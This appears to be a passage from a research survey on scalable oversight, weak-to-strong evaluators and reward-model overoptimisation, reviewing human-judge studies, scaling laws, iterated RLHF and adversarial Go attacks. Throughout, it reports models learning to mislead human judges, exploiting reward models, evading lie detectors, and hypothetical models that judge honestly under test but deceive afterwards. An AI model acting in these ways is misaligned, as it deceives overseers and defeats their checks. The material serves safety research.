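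Safety also depends on facts outside the code, such as what the user wanted, which other systems the program can reach and how people will respond to what it does. Yang and colleagues observe that training signals become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they rely less on independent evidence. For most safety judgements, that evidence would have to come from people or other models.

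If an evaluator reports a backdoor in a program, it may be able to supply an input that triggers the backdoor, and anyone can then confirm the "unsafe" verdict by running the program on an isolated computer. No single run can confirm a "safe" verdict. DeepSeek's procedure labels a proof correct when repeated searches find nothing wrong, and a mathematician with enough time could check a sample of those labels by formalising the proofs. A developer who labelled programs safe because repeated searches found nothing wrong would have no equivalent way to find out how many of the labels were wrong.

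## Experiments with human judges

No program can verify that AI behaviour is safe the way a proof checker verifies a proof, so developers mostly rely on people to judge which behaviour is acceptable. Several research teams have paid people to judge AI outputs for which the teams already had the correct verdicts. These experiments show where human labels are wrong and let researchers compare human and AI judges on the same cases.

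### How people come to approve wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human judges' errors before and after a model was trained to win approval. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Readers with no time limit had already determined which answer was right. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

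For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on human verdicts about such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded a program if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. They chose two because reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table gives the percentage of their verdicts that were wrong and the percentage of wrong outputs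 that they approved.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models barely improved at either task, but judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the specialised reward model, the judges did worse than chance.

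The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier model's and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of a judge's three to five tests, while the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model also wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so judges could not follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. On the reading task, the trained model invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself.

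The cause of these results is seriously disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training software had cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words). By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded.

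Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full stories, a newer Llama model and a prompt to reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model did not learn the task, but it does not fully explain why reward and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

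The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and it limited programs to a length that may have encouraged dense code. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. In a reply on the same page, the original team argues that withholding the story was realistic because people with little time cannot check a long text either.

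The judges' mistakes are not in dispute, but it is uncertain how often ordinary training produces outputs this misleading. The reading task resembles the problem of superhuman work in that the judges lack the information they need to judge correctly, as would people judging a million-line program. But the model being overseen on such a program would presumably have that information, so it could earn a high score by being right, which the model in the reading task usually could not do.

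### AI judges against paid reviewers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison on code by OpenAI. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write criticisms of programs. To get bugs whose locations they knew, they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each as if they had found it in a review. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience with Python, then reviewed the code, taking about 50 minutes per program.

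Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred model-written criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, and then to their unfamiliarity with some of the software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They expect that some people could beat the models. A critic can also raise its bug count by reporting more problems, and the longer criticisms did contain more invented bugs. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer.

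*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared human raters with an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The AI searched the web, assessed each sentence 50 times and gave its most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. Individual raters, recruited online and also able to search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers took the correct verdicts from more careful human raters, so the experiment could not have shown the AI to be better than those raters.

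*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader comparison with recent models, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 cases. The cases came from eight datasets, which included lies told by language models, sabotage by AI agents, unsafe plans for robots, bias, and factual questions. The most common answer among three raters for each case was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a Claude Sonnet model.

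The near tie partly reflects how the researchers chose the material. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because combining judges cannot help much if one is almost always right. They rejected one test of backdoor detection because the model scored 95.8%. So the averages do not show how people and AI compare on safety judgements in general. In these datasets, people corrected the model relatively often on deception, and on bias the model was more often right where people were wrong.

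None of these studies found a superhuman evaluator as defined at the start, because such an evaluator would have to beat the best human judges, and the people in the studies were contractors, students and online workers. But similar people supply many of the labels used in training, so an AI judge that beats them could already improve on those labels.

### Two judges with different mistakes

AI and human judges can work together if they can correct each other's mistakes. How much this helps depends on how often they misjudge the same cases. Suppose two judges each judge 900 of 1,000 programs correctly. The table shows the results if their errors are independent or identical.

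| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 900 |
| Only one right | 180 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 100 |
| Accuracy if one always believes the right judge | 99% | 90% |

A second judge who makes the same errors as the first adds nothing. If their errors are independent, agreement is strong evidence, because the judges are right on 810 of the 820 programs on which they agree. On the remaining 180 programs, someone must decide which judge to believe. Choosing at random would be right for half of them, giving an overall accuracy of 90%, the same as either judge alone. A rule that picked the right judge three times in four would raise overall accuracy to 94.5%.

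Shi and colleagues describe the possible gain with two quantities. The *opportunity* is the share of cases in which people are right and the AI is wrong, and the *risk* is the share in which the AI is right and people are wrong. Someone who always knew whom to believe would have an accuracy of

$$\text{AI's accuracy} + \text{opportunity},$$

and the gain over the better judge would equal the smaller of the two shares. For Sonnet and the human committees, the opportunity was 12.7% and the risk was 15.5%. Perfect choices would therefore have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%.

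The researchers tried to achieve this gain in several ways. The simplest method used the AI's answer, but switched to the human answer when the AI's confidence fell below a threshold. Another used whichever answer came with more confidence, after adjusting the confidence scores to match how often each source had been right on training cases. A third used separate statistical models to predict whether each source was correct. Methods for measuring the AI's confidence included asking the AI directly and checking how often five attempts gave the same answer.

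Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of judge, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone. This was despite choosing the best decision rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which should have made the methods look better than they were.

The confidence scores were too uninformative for deciding whether a person or an AI should answer a question. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one right and one wrong, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 64% for the human committees, with confidence measured by how much the raters agreed. Asking a language model to choose between a person and an AI from the question alone worked no better.

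Combining human and AI verdicts raised overall fact-checking accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% in a study by Jain and colleagues. They used the human majority vote whenever 62% or fewer of the AI's usable assessments agreed. On the 280 sentences where this happened, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a simple combination gained only 0.4 points over AI alone, and people were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9% of cases.

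This problem gets harder as the evaluator improves. Suppose an evaluator is right in 99% of cases and reviewers in 80%, with independent errors. They would disagree in 206 of 1,000 cases, and the reviewers would be right in only 8 of those. Overruling the evaluator would help only if something other than the reviewers' opinion could identify those 8 cases.

### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

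Scalable oversight instead uses AI to help people reach better verdicts themselves. Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with reasons, in random order and with none marked as preferred. In the other, a Gemini model divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the list of answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But people became more accurate on cases the model got right and less accurate on cases it got wrong. On cases that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list. On cases that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions.

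The same happened with safety judgements. The committees recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe robot plans without help, 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the dataset of lies, when the model's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On one set of factual questions, the smaller questions left people little to do because the model had already filled in 96% of the answers.

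The researchers cannot confirm that they assigned raters to the kinds of help at random, so some of the differences may come from the raters rather than the help. The assistants could not search the web, which may explain why the list reduced accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 points.

The form of help seems to matter a great deal. Jain and colleagues showed raters only the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. Using these raters for the low-confidence sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Showing raters the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. But as raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful.

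This makes accuracy an incomplete measure of whether help improves training labels. Suppose reviewers working alone mislabel 200 of 1,000 programs at random, while reviewers with an AI assistant mislabel only 120, all of which the assistant also gets wrong. A student model can average out the random mistakes, but it may learn to reproduce the assistant's, especially if the two models are similar. The unassisted labels could then produce the better evaluator, even though they are less accurate. Shi and colleagues' results raise this possibility, but they did not test it by training an evaluator on their labels.

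### Errors that AI models share

A developer might avoid the limits of human judges by having several AI models check each other. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% when their errors are identical. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that similarity between models makes such checks less reliable.

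The measurements by Shi and colleagues support this concern. The errors of Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, although different companies developed the two models. The correlation between people's errors and either model's was about 0.41. Someone who always knew which of the two models to believe would have been right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for someone who always knew whether to believe a model or people. For two judges who are each right 90% of the time, the best possible accuracy would be about 95.3% with a correlation of 0.41 and 93.6% with a correlation of 0.60.

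Models may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar training methods. Shared mistakes are a particular problem when the evaluator resembles the overseen model. If neither recognises a certain kind of vulnerability, the overseen model will write it by accident and the evaluator will approve it. People may improve the evaluation even when they are less accurate than a second AI judge, but only while they still catch some errors that the models miss.

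### Better labels and better generalisation

Scalable oversight tries to improve the labels, and weak-to-strong training tries to make better use of them. Jan Leike described several ways to join the two in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*:

- People compare answers with help from an AI assistant. The developer uses these comparisons, and the best available weak-to-strong method, to turn the strongest model into a reward model, which then trains other models.
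- People judge debates between AI systems, and the strongest model learns to extend their judgements to new debates.
- AI systems divide a task into parts until they cannot divide it further. A reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods judges the smallest parts.
- Developers use scalable oversight wherever people can judge with help, and rely on generalisation only for the remaining tasks.
- One method checks the other. For example, a developer trains a model with a weak-to-strong reward model and then asks people with an AI assistant to look for problems in its behaviour.

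Using one method to check the other may be the most valuable of these, because neither has to work perfectly. Leike dislikes relying on generalisation alone where nobody can check the result, which he calls a "leap of faith".

Leike roughly estimates how much each part might contribute to closing the plan's assumed gap of four orders of magnitude of effective compute. Simple weak-to-strong training might cover one, and the fact that judging is easier than doing might cover one or two more. Scalable oversight or other methods would then have to cover the last one or two. The second figure has some basis in experience with an early OpenAI model, where the workers' ability to judge answers exceeded their ability to write them by the equivalent of two or three orders of magnitude. But Leike calls the figure of four an educated guess with sizeable error bars.

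Ansh Radhakrishnan and co-authors argue in a post on the forum LessWrong that researchers should treat the two approaches as a single research direction. Both deal with a supervisor who is weaker than the model, so any new method from one approach should have to beat the best methods from the other. They also suggest two ways to combine the approaches.

In one possible experiment, the model criticises two answers, then a person compares them and states how confident they are. The developer trains the reward model only on the confident comparisons, or on all of them with a version of Burns and colleagues' confidence loss. This could work well if people know when they can't judge the answers. But on the reading questions in the study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training the model made judges more likely to approve wrong answers with complete confidence, so filtering by confidence could keep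 some of the worst labels.

In another setup, a person divides a task among copies of a weaker model, and a stronger model learns to imitate the team's verdicts. The developer adds random errors to those verdicts, hoping that the stronger model will learn something more reliable than an imitation of the team. Burns and colleagues' experiments with artificial supervisors give little reason to expect this, because the student model removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

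The two approaches have been hard to study together because scalable oversight needs a weak model that can at least follow instructions. The smallest supervisors in Burns and colleagues' experiments could not have contributed a useful criticism. Radhakrishnan and co-authors expect this problem to matter less as models improve, because even a much weaker model could then take part.

### Someone has to know the answer

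Each of these experiments needs correct verdicts, so somebody must be able to judge the task even when the judges in the experiment cannot. McAleese and colleagues knew where the bugs were because a contractor had inserted them, which limits the test to bugs that a contractor can invent. The reading task used the verdicts of people who had more time, and the fact-checking study used those of more careful raters.

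The accuracy of the labels also limits what the experiments can measure. Shi and colleagues required each dataset's labels to be at least 90% accurate, which is a demanding standard for this kind of material. But if one label in ten is wrong, an evaluator can still lose marks for a correct judgment, as in any test against human labels.

Radhakrishnan and co-authors suggest testing evaluators in fields that are hard but where people can check the answers, such as cryptography. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, but people understand it better because they have worked on it for longer. Researchers could take the model they intend to rely on for safety judgements and test it on difficult cryptographic designs with known flaws. The evaluator would then face problems as hard as the real ones, and the remaining uncertainty would be whether its skill transfers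 from one subject to another. Their intuition is that this is more likely than transfer from easy cases to hard ones. They also point out that a model could probably tell the two subjects apart, so a deceptive model could judge honestly in the test and dishonestly afterwards.

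## Experiments in which a model is trained against its evaluator

An evaluator can do well on a fixed set of cases and still fail as a reward model, because training changes the cases it has to judge. Suppose an evaluator scores 999 programs in 1,000 accurately but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is worthless. A test on a few hundred programs could easily miss the problem. If someone generates one program, it has a 0.1% chance of being worthless. If they generate 1,000 and keep the one with the highest score, the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Reinforcement learning applies this kind of selection repeatedly.

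Some evaluator errors are harmless when a model is optimised against the evaluator. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator that scores every output too high by the same amount. It ranks outputs exactly as a perfect evaluator would, so choosing the output it scores highest does no damage, however many candidates there are. The damage depends on whether the errors favour behaviour that optimisation makes more common. Depending on how the errors relate to that behaviour, true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

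### A large reward model in place of the truth

Measuring true quality repeatedly as optimisation pressure increases would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by treating the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the gold score.

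They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the answers have the same distribution as the original model's and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

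$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{KL}$, the following formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, $\alpha$ determines how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ determines how much the evaluator's errors reduce it. The table uses invented values for best-of-n sampling, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$. A score of 0 is the original model's average.

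| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

The true score peaks near the best of 12 answers and falls back to its starting value near the best of 1,400. Someone who saw only the evaluator's score would think the answers were still improving.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it made a real prediction. Under this formula, the whole gain has gone at twice the distance $d$ at which the score peaks. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it has gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning also moves a model much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method says little about the other. (The second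 formula cannot be right very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.)

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods like DPO, which train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for the truth. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

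### Why the true score falls

Random noise in the evaluator cannot explain the fall. If the evaluator's score is true quality plus independent noise, an above-average score reflects partly higher quality and partly favourable noise, in proportion to their variances. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be 1.6 points above average in quality. The score overstates the improvement, but under the usual assumptions about noise, a higher score still means higher expected quality.

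Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, so the evaluator learns to reward length. Training then produces answers far longer than any the evaluator has seen, and beyond some point the extra length makes them worse. Similarly, code reviewers might prefer programs with more error handling, and training might eventually produce programs with so much of it that people can't find the main logic.

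Larger reward models did better. In best-of-n sampling, both constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size, while in reinforcement learning $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ fell. In the invented example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from the best of 12 to the best of 43 and raises it from 0.63 to 0.83. More training data also helped, though reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

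Gao and colleagues also compared two sizes of the model being optimised, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly encouraging for a plan in which the overseen model keeps getting more capable. But they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for models that can.

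The experiment also differs from the proposal in a way that probably makes its results too optimistic. The gold model was larger than the reward models that learned from it, and its labels were correct by definition. A superhuman evaluator would learn from people less capable than itself, whose labels would contain mistakes. Making the evaluator larger reduces the errors it makes in learning from its labels, but may not correct mistakes in the labels themselves, and the model trained against it could learn to exploit those mistakes just as well.

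### How well accuracy predicts the result

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a fixed test set. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the results of training a model against a reward model. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the labels in the training data. They then treated each in turn as the truth and the other nine as evaluators, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the evaluator's accuracy with the share of the possible improvement lost by optimising against the evaluator instead of the truth.

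The rank correlation between accuracy and the result was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 would mean that the evaluators' order by accuracy exactly matched their order by result. For safety prompts alone, it was 0.69 and 0.53. Evaluators with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The ten evaluators differed mainly in the number of random errors in their labels, so the correlation might well be lower for evaluators that make different kinds of mistakes.

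The choice of test cases also matters. Accuracy in telling mediocre answers from poor ones better predicted how well an evaluator worked for best-of-n sampling, while accuracy in telling good answers from mediocre ones better predicted how well it worked for reinforcement learning. This makes sense because reinforcement learning optimises harder, so the evaluator soon has to choose between answers that are all fairly good. For a superhuman evaluator, people would often find these cases the hardest to label.

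Experiments with more recent models show that the more accurate evaluator can even be the worse reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, with other language models as judges. They treated the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge as the truth. This judge had learned from Reddit votes and agreed with those votes on 79% of the story pairs held out from its training. The smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were of two types. "Thinking" judges reasoned before giving a verdict and learned by reinforcement learning. "Answer-only" judges gave a verdict immediately and learned by imitating correct verdicts.

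Thinking judges agreed with the large judge more often than answer-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story writer reached higher quality when trained against an answer-only judge. Raychev and colleagues measured quality with Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses in pairwise comparisons into a single number. With four-billion-parameter judges and writers, the writer trained against the answer-only judge peaked at 961. The one trained against the thinking judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of the run. On the usual Elo scale, that 302-point drop means the large judge would prefer a story from the writer's peak to one from the end of the run about 85% of the time.

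That thinking judge was right on 83.2% of the test pairs. The same model without any training as a judge was right on only 60.0%, yet the writer trained against it finished at 542, slightly higher than the 501 of the writer trained against the thinking judge. The writer trained against the thinking judge wrote much better stories for part of the run, so a developer who knew when to stop training would still choose that judge. Thinking judges from midway through their own training sometimes made better reward models than the more accurate final versions.

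These results do not show that reasoning makes an evaluator easier to exploit, because the two types of judge were trained by different methods, which could explain the difference. The large judge was also an answer-only model, so the smaller answer-only judges may have shared more of its peculiarities than the reasoning judges did. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the test with a different model as the ground truth, the result was inconclusive. They did find that larger answer-only judges kept improving the stories even when the judge was larger than the writer, which supports using the most capable model available as the evaluator.

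### Retraining and combining reward models

The simplest remedy is to stop training early, but this requires knowing where the true score peaks. Another common remedy is to penalise KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved but did not raise the true score at any given distance. They caution that this result may depend on the settings.

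A developer can also retrain the evaluator during the run. Every so often, people label answers from the latest version of the overseen model, and a new reward model learns from these labels. The evaluator then sees the odd answers that training has begun to produce. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into $k$ equal rounds changes the formula to

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

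With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $d = 4$, the true score is 1.78 after one round, 2.89 after two and 4.00 after four. The formula cannot hold for every number of rounds, since it would allow unlimited improvement.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining the evaluator over four rounds. A reward model with seven billion parameters provided the true score, and the evaluators had 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the true score collapsed below its starting point once the KL divergence passed about 200. With retraining, it stayed positive at the same divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

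The best results came from training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restarting the overseen model from its original version each time. Gao and colleagues' formula assumes instead that the overseen model continues from where it stopped. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the same model in this way, it overoptimised in the second round and never recovered. In a comparison run that restarted from the original version, the results improved with each round. So a developer who replaces a faulty evaluator may also have to discard the model that trained against it.

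Retraining needs labels for the newest outputs. In this experiment, the large reward model could always supply them. On work that people cannot judge, the labels would come from reviewers who may miss the same flaws in every round. Retraining could then remove only the exploits that reviewers notice.

Combining several reward models requires no new labels. If one of them overrates very long answers and the others do not, their average score is less misleading, and their lowest score is safer still. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed using such groups, called ensembles, with cautious ways of combining their scores. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments with the smaller evaluators, averaging the reward models from all rounds did no better than the latest one alone. With the larger evaluators, using either the average or the lowest score improved results substantially,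 and by the fourth round the results were close to those of retraining on all the labels.

An ensemble of reward models, like a group of AI judges that check each other, helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models with separate pretraining made a better ensemble than ones that differed only in their later training. Some exploits still worked on every member, because the members had all learned the same misleading pattern from the preference data.

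Other researchers try to make a single reward model harder to exploit. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces overoptimisation partly to the usual training method, which makes the sizes of the model's internal activations vary too much. It proposes penalising extreme scores during training. This may correct faults caused by the training method, but there is no reason to expect it to correct mistakes in the labels.

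### Weak-to-strong reward models under pressure

Burns and colleagues left open whether a reward model trained by a weaker supervisor could withstand reinforcement learning, even if it had recovered most of the performance gap. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Jan Leike called this an important question that his team had not yet studied. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test.

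The closest results measure accuracy on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues found that weak-to-strong reward models could do well on their own dataset and poorly on others. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the data change, naive weak-to-strong training often leaves the strong model less accurate than its weak supervisor. Optimising against an evaluator also changes the data, towards outputs that the evaluator scores more highly. These results therefore suggest that true quality could fall under optimisation, but they do not show how quickly.

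Some experiments in earlier sections trained a model against an evaluator with limited supervision. Sun and colleagues used evaluators trained on easy mathematics problems, and Wen, Ankner and colleagues used a reward model trained without human labels. Both found the results useful, but neither gradually increased the optimisation pressure to see when true quality would start to fall.

A direct test would combine the methods of Burns and Gao. A large gold model would train a weak supervisor, which would label data for a strong reward model. The experimenters would then optimise a language model separately against the weak supervisor, the strong reward model, and another strong reward model trained on the gold labels. If the true score under the strong model trained on weak labels peaked almost as late and as high as under the one trained on gold labels, the weak labels would have done little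 harm. If it peaked as early as under the weak supervisor, the strong model's higher accuracy would help little in training. Since strong students tend to remove random mistakes and keep systematic ones, the test might show a larger initial gain and then a similar fall, but this is a guess.

Mathematics could provide a version of this experiment in which correctness can be checked without another reward model. In the design described in the LessWrong post *best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning*, a weak model writes solutions to competition problems, and a classifier learns to distinguish reasoning that leads to right answers from reasoning that leads to wrong ones. The classifier then picks the solution it scores highest from a growing number of solutions to new problems, and the experimenter checks whether the final answer is right. Training the classifier on a weak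 supervisor's labels instead would turn this into a test of weak-to-strong evaluators.

### Lie detectors as rewards

An evaluator might be harder to fool if it could use the overseen model's internal activations as well as its output. One such evaluator is a lie detector, a classifier that learns from examples of honest and deceptive answers. If developers use the detector in training, the overseen model may learn to lie in ways the detector misses, which would leave them with a dishonest model and no working detector.

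In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) let a lie detector influence which answers training rewarded. Some models became honest, and others learned to evade the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector caught a larger share of lies, and when a stronger penalty kept the model close to its original version. Evasion was more likely when the model explored many different answers of its own during training. Methods that learned from a fixed set of answers produced much less deception.

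How much a model explores can determine whether it learns to lie. Suppose an honest answer gets a reward of 0.5, a lie that the detector misses gets 1, and a lie that it catches gets −1. If the detector catches 80% of lies, lying gets −0.6 on average, so honesty is rewarded more. But if the detector catches only 10% of lies told in some unusual style, a lie in that style gets 0.8 on average, more than an honest answer. A model that never tries the style will learn to be honest, while one that explores enough may find it and then use it all the time. A detector that catches more lies leaves fewer such styles to find, and the penalty for caught lies makes those styles harder to reach.

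The researchers knew that some models had become evasive because the experiment used lies they could identify. With lies that nobody can check, the detector would flag few lies whether the model had become honest or evasive. A developer could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checking, but this works only if a model that learns to evade the first detector does not also evade the second.

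### Superhuman on average, beatable in the worst case

In the game of Go, a program's worst-case performance can be far below its average. KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained solely to beat it. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was a poor player in general and human amateurs could beat it. It won by steering KataGo into unusual positions where a group of stones formed a loop and KataGo treated its own endangered stones as safe.

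The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and a strong human player learned to carry it out unaided. Ordinary play had not revealed the weakness, because neither people nor programs had much reason to create the positions that expose it.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three ways to fix the weakness in KataGo: training it on positions from the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different kind of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attack, but none withstood a new opponent trained specifically to beat the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one.

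A superhuman evaluator could have the same problem. If it judges code better than the best reviewers on ordinary programs, it meets the definition of superhuman, even if a strange kind of program fools it every time. Go also has exact rules and lets a defender generate unlimited practice games with known winners, advantages that safety judgements lack.

The Go results are more worrying for reward models than for safety classifiers. The Go attackers could play a fixed opponent as often as they liked and knew after each game whether they had won. A model in reinforcement learning is in a similar position, since it gets a score for every attempt. A user trying to get past a safety classifier usually has far fewer attempts, and the operator can block accounts that keep failing. The Go results also suggest a use for weaker judges. An amateur watching the game might have seen that KataGo's stones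 were in danger, and human reviewers may similarly catch some outputs that fool a superhuman evaluator, if those outputs contain something people can recognise as wrong.

### Correct rewards and good motives

A further objection is that the overseen model could learn the wrong motives even if the evaluator had none of these weaknesses and scored every output correctly. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a general form of this argument. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can lead to the same behaviour. One model may write secure code because it aims to do what the user wants, another because it aims for a high score, and a third because it expects developers to change it if it does anything else. All three get the same rewards, so the rewards do not favour the first. The models would behave differently only when something changes, for example when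 the second finds a way to alter its own score or the third concludes that nobody is checking.

Leike raises a related worry about relying on generalisation for tasks that people cannot check. He expects superhuman models to understand when developers are relying on it, so this is a natural point for a model with bad motives to turn against them.

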